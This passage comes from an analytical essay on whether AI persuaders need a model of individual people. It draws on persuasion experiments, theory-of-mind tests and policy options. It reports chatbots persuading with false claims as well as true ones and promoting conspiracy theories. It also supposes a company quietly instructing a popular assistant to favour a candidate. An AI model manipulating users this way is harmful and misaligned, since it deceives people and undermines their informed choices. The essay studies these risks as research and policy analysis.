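The premise is most plausible when the persuader needs one particular person. Someone who needs the signature of Daniel, the planning officer, has nobody else to try. Even then, "requires" is too strong, because a generic appeal sometimes succeeds, as some of the generic phishing emails did. An accurate model of the target should matter more when the persuader has less freedom to choose the target and when the target has more reason to refuse.

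Moore and colleagues divide persuasion in MindGames, the game with hidden preferences, into getting people to reveal what they know and want, and working out which facts would then change their choice. OpenAI's o3 was much better than humans at the second task but mostly failed when it first had to draw the information out of the bot it was trying to persuade, which suggests that drawing it out is the hard part. A guarded official or a practiced negotiator behaves more like the bot than like the people who volunteered what they cared about, so o3's weakness would probably matter more with such a person than with a survey participant.

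### Is knowing people on average a world model?

The second premise might also be false if a system can have a model of people in general without a model of any individual. A language model trained on millions of arguments, along with people's reactions to them, may have learned which arguments tend to work. It is unclear whether that counts as a representation that supports prediction and planning.

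A life insurer can't say when Ruth will die, but it can predict quite accurately how many of 10,000 women her age will die this year and set its prices accordingly. Its table of death rates represents part of the world and supports both prediction and decisions. People who think knowledge of averages is enough would say that a persuader who knows what moves most listeners has a model of people in the same sense.

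The reward model in the British experiments is an explicit case of simple planning. It picked the draft reply that it predicted would shift a listener's view the most, although it looked only one reply ahead. It worked even without personal data.

The opposing answer is that the insurer's table describes deaths without explaining them. If a new disease appears, the table stays out of date until enough people have died to change it, while a doctor who understands the disease can tell right away who is in danger. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, whose work Moore and colleagues discuss, argue that our everyday understanding of minds is like a scientific theory. We explain people's behavior by beliefs and desires we can't see, much as physicists explain falling objects by gravity. On this view, a record of which arguments usually work is not a model of people, because it leaves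 out the causes.

Suppose earlier trials have shown that cheaper electricity is the best argument for a wind farm, and then the company withdraws the discount it promised the village. A campaigner who has only the trial results may keep talking about bills, but one who knows that villagers liked the argument because they expected to share the profit will drop it. Moore and colleagues suspect that o3 was more like the first campaigner and may have retrieved familiar arguments associated with the topic.

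Newer models may be less limited. Slater and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about what characters in a story believed, and whether they could bring about those beliefs by moving people and objects. When the tasks involved false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times lower when it had to act than when it had to answer questions. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. This shows that systems that learn from text need not be worse at planning to change beliefs than at predicting them, though it doesn't show that GPT-5 represents beliefs as causes.

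Choosing between the two answers matters less for the skeptical argument than one might expect, because neither choice saves it.

| What "model" means | Does changing opinions on average require one? | Do language models have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that predicts which arguments move most people | Yes, apart from luck | It seems so, since they choose such arguments |
| A representation of one person's beliefs and desires as causes of what that person does | Apparently not | Disputed: o3 showed no sign of one in the hidden games, and GPT-5 did better on a related task |

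In the first sense of "model", persuasion does require a model of the person, but language models have one. In the second sense, language models may lack such a model, but persuasion doesn't require it, at least for changing opinions. The argument looks convincing only if "model" changes meaning between the premises.

Whether AI persuaders have only associations or some grasp of causes matters for predicting where they will fail. With only associations, they should do badly when circumstances change suddenly, when a listener reacts unusually, or when success depends on making several moves in the right order. With some grasp of causes, they should cope better, and evidence from familiar policy debates would understate what they can do elsewhere. The distinction also affects how to interpret safety tests. A poor score on a theory-of-mind test may be some reassurance about a model that has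 to win over Daniel, but not about one that will discuss taxes with a million people.

### What skeptics can still reply

Skeptics can question the danger of AI persuasion without the argument about world models, by pointing out that its effects are small or fade. In the contest with the debaters, only about 15% of the AI's effect on opinions remained after several months.

How much this matters depends on timing and reach. If chatbots talked to one voter in ten just before an election and changed the votes of 2% of them, they would shift 0.2% of all votes. If those votes came from the rival candidate, the gap between the two would change by 0.4 points. At that rate, chatbots would have to reach a quarter of all voters to erase a one-point lead. A campaign like this could decide a very close election but not most elections. Fading would hardly matter if the campaign began shortly before the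 vote, but it is a better reason not to worry about slow changes in public opinion.

Another reply is that the participants were paid to listen, and the researchers largely agree. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the attention in their petition experiments as captive, and suggest that getting people to engage may be a bigger obstacle than choosing the right technique. Hölbling and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time in real settings and include participants from outside the rich Western countries where most participants live.

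This is probably the best reason to doubt that the experimental effects would carry over to an ordinary election campaign. It applies less to a persuader who already has an audience. People ask chatbots for help with work, health and travel without being paid to, and a company or government that controls a popular assistant could add instructions about a candidate. Users might notice and leave, which none of these experiments tested. But the reply concerns how many people a persuader can reach, which is as much a problem for a human canvasser as for an AI, so it doesn't support the claim that language models can't persuade because they don't understand people.

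Skeptics can also say that an AI that persuades by supplying facts is only as persuasive as the facts that support its position. If so, its persuasion would tend to favor the truth, and an AI that makes people better informed is not much of a threat.

The main evidence against the argument from missing world models comes from the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, where false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. The British experiments also found no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the number of claims. Listeners presumably could not tell true claims from false ones during a short chat. LeCun's point that language models predict words and don't really know facts is little reason to expect them to persuade poorly, since the listener often doesn't know the facts either.

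The skeptic is still partly right, because GPT-4o became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when it was instructed to make only accurate claims. But somebody who wants to spread a conspiracy theory would leave that instruction out. Facts also mattered much less when the goal was to get a signature.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is harder to assess, because almost none of the evidence concerns people acting against their own interests. Moving a slider or giving away part of a small bonus barely affects their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the same complaint about earlier tests, including one in which participants could give up a small bonus to charity, something many people do willingly. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as false or soon to be false. The contest with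 debaters and canvassers doesn't show that the persuasion prediction is false. It shows that AI can beat trained humans at changing opinions and raising small donations, but neither requires anyone to act against their own interests.

The phrase "against their own self-interest" can mean two things, however. A man who gives his savings to a stranger, knowing he will get nothing back, acts against his interest as he sees it. A mother who refuses a vaccine for her daughter because a chatbot has convinced her it is poisonous believes she is protecting her family. Persuading the man is very hard, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that AI will do no better at it than a skilled human. Persuading the mother only requires changing what she believes. The experiments measured changes in belief, although most did not check whether behavior followed. The prediction can therefore hold for deliberate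 self-sacrifice while people are still harmed by false beliefs.

Fraud lies between these cases. A victim who clicks on a fake invitation harms himself because he is wrong about who sent it. Quizzes with prize money, in which a chatbot argues for wrong answers, come closer to a proper test because the listener loses money by agreeing, but he doesn't know about the loss. To test the prediction in its strict sense, researchers would have to let people earn money, tell them plainly how much of it they will lose by agreeing, and compare the AI with trained persuaders as that amount rises.

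### Limits on personal data and rules about accuracy

If a generic argument produces most of the persuasive effect, a machine's poor grasp of individuals does not protect against mass persuasion, and limits on personal data would do little to prevent it. Judging by the British experiments, chatbots would lose about a twentieth of their effect on opinions if a law stopped campaigns from giving them any information about voters. The law would not affect what voters say during the conversation, so a chatbot could still learn Ruth's reasons for opposing the wind farm by asking her.

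Data limits would do more against other kinds of influence. They would make it harder to find people who already support a cause and need only a nudge to act. They would also make fraud messages somewhat less convincing, which matters most when the attacker is targeting one particular employee. There are also good reasons to protect personal data that are unrelated to persuasion, since Ruth may not want a stranger to know her income or illnesses even if he could do nothing with the information.

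Accuracy rules would address more of the mechanism, because false claims help an AI keep talking. Their effect would depend on the subject. On a conspiracy theory, where the honest case is weak, a rule could prevent much of the harm if the AI obeyed it. On the minimum wage, both sides have many true arguments, so the AI would lose little of its persuasive power, though voters would get better information. Such a rule would not stop an AI from misleading people with a selection of true facts. It would also do little to slow signature collection, where promises and plans worked better than facts about the issue.

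A developer can train its own chatbot to refuse to argue for falsehoods, and GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for conspiracy theories. But nobody can enforce such a refusal on a model that a propagandist runs on his own computer, and even a model small enough to run on a laptop was persuasive in the British experiments.

A more direct measure would limit how much the AI writes, since it lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Requiring political chatbots to keep their answers short would remove much of their advantage. It would also make them worse at explaining a tax reform to someone who wants to understand it, and few voters would welcome that.

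### The fear of a machine that reads everyone

The same evidence does not support the opposite fear, that a machine will study each person and find the words that will persuade them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, an issue of his newsletter with "Superpersuasion" in its title, concludes from the contest with the debaters that AI can "decisively out-persuade humans". That fairly describes the result in text conversations, but "superpersuasion" may suggest an insight into people that the experiment did not find.

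A persuader that relies on saying a lot is easier to resist than one that knows its listener's weak points. People can stop reading, put off the decision until the next day, or check a claim themselves, as the student did with the malicious code. These habits would help less against a machine that understood the person well, because it could anticipate which of them that person relies on.

Clark's worry could still prove right, since nobody has tested an assistant with a year of someone's messages. For now, a campaign that wants to change public opinion has more reason to spend money on getting people into conversations than on buying their data.
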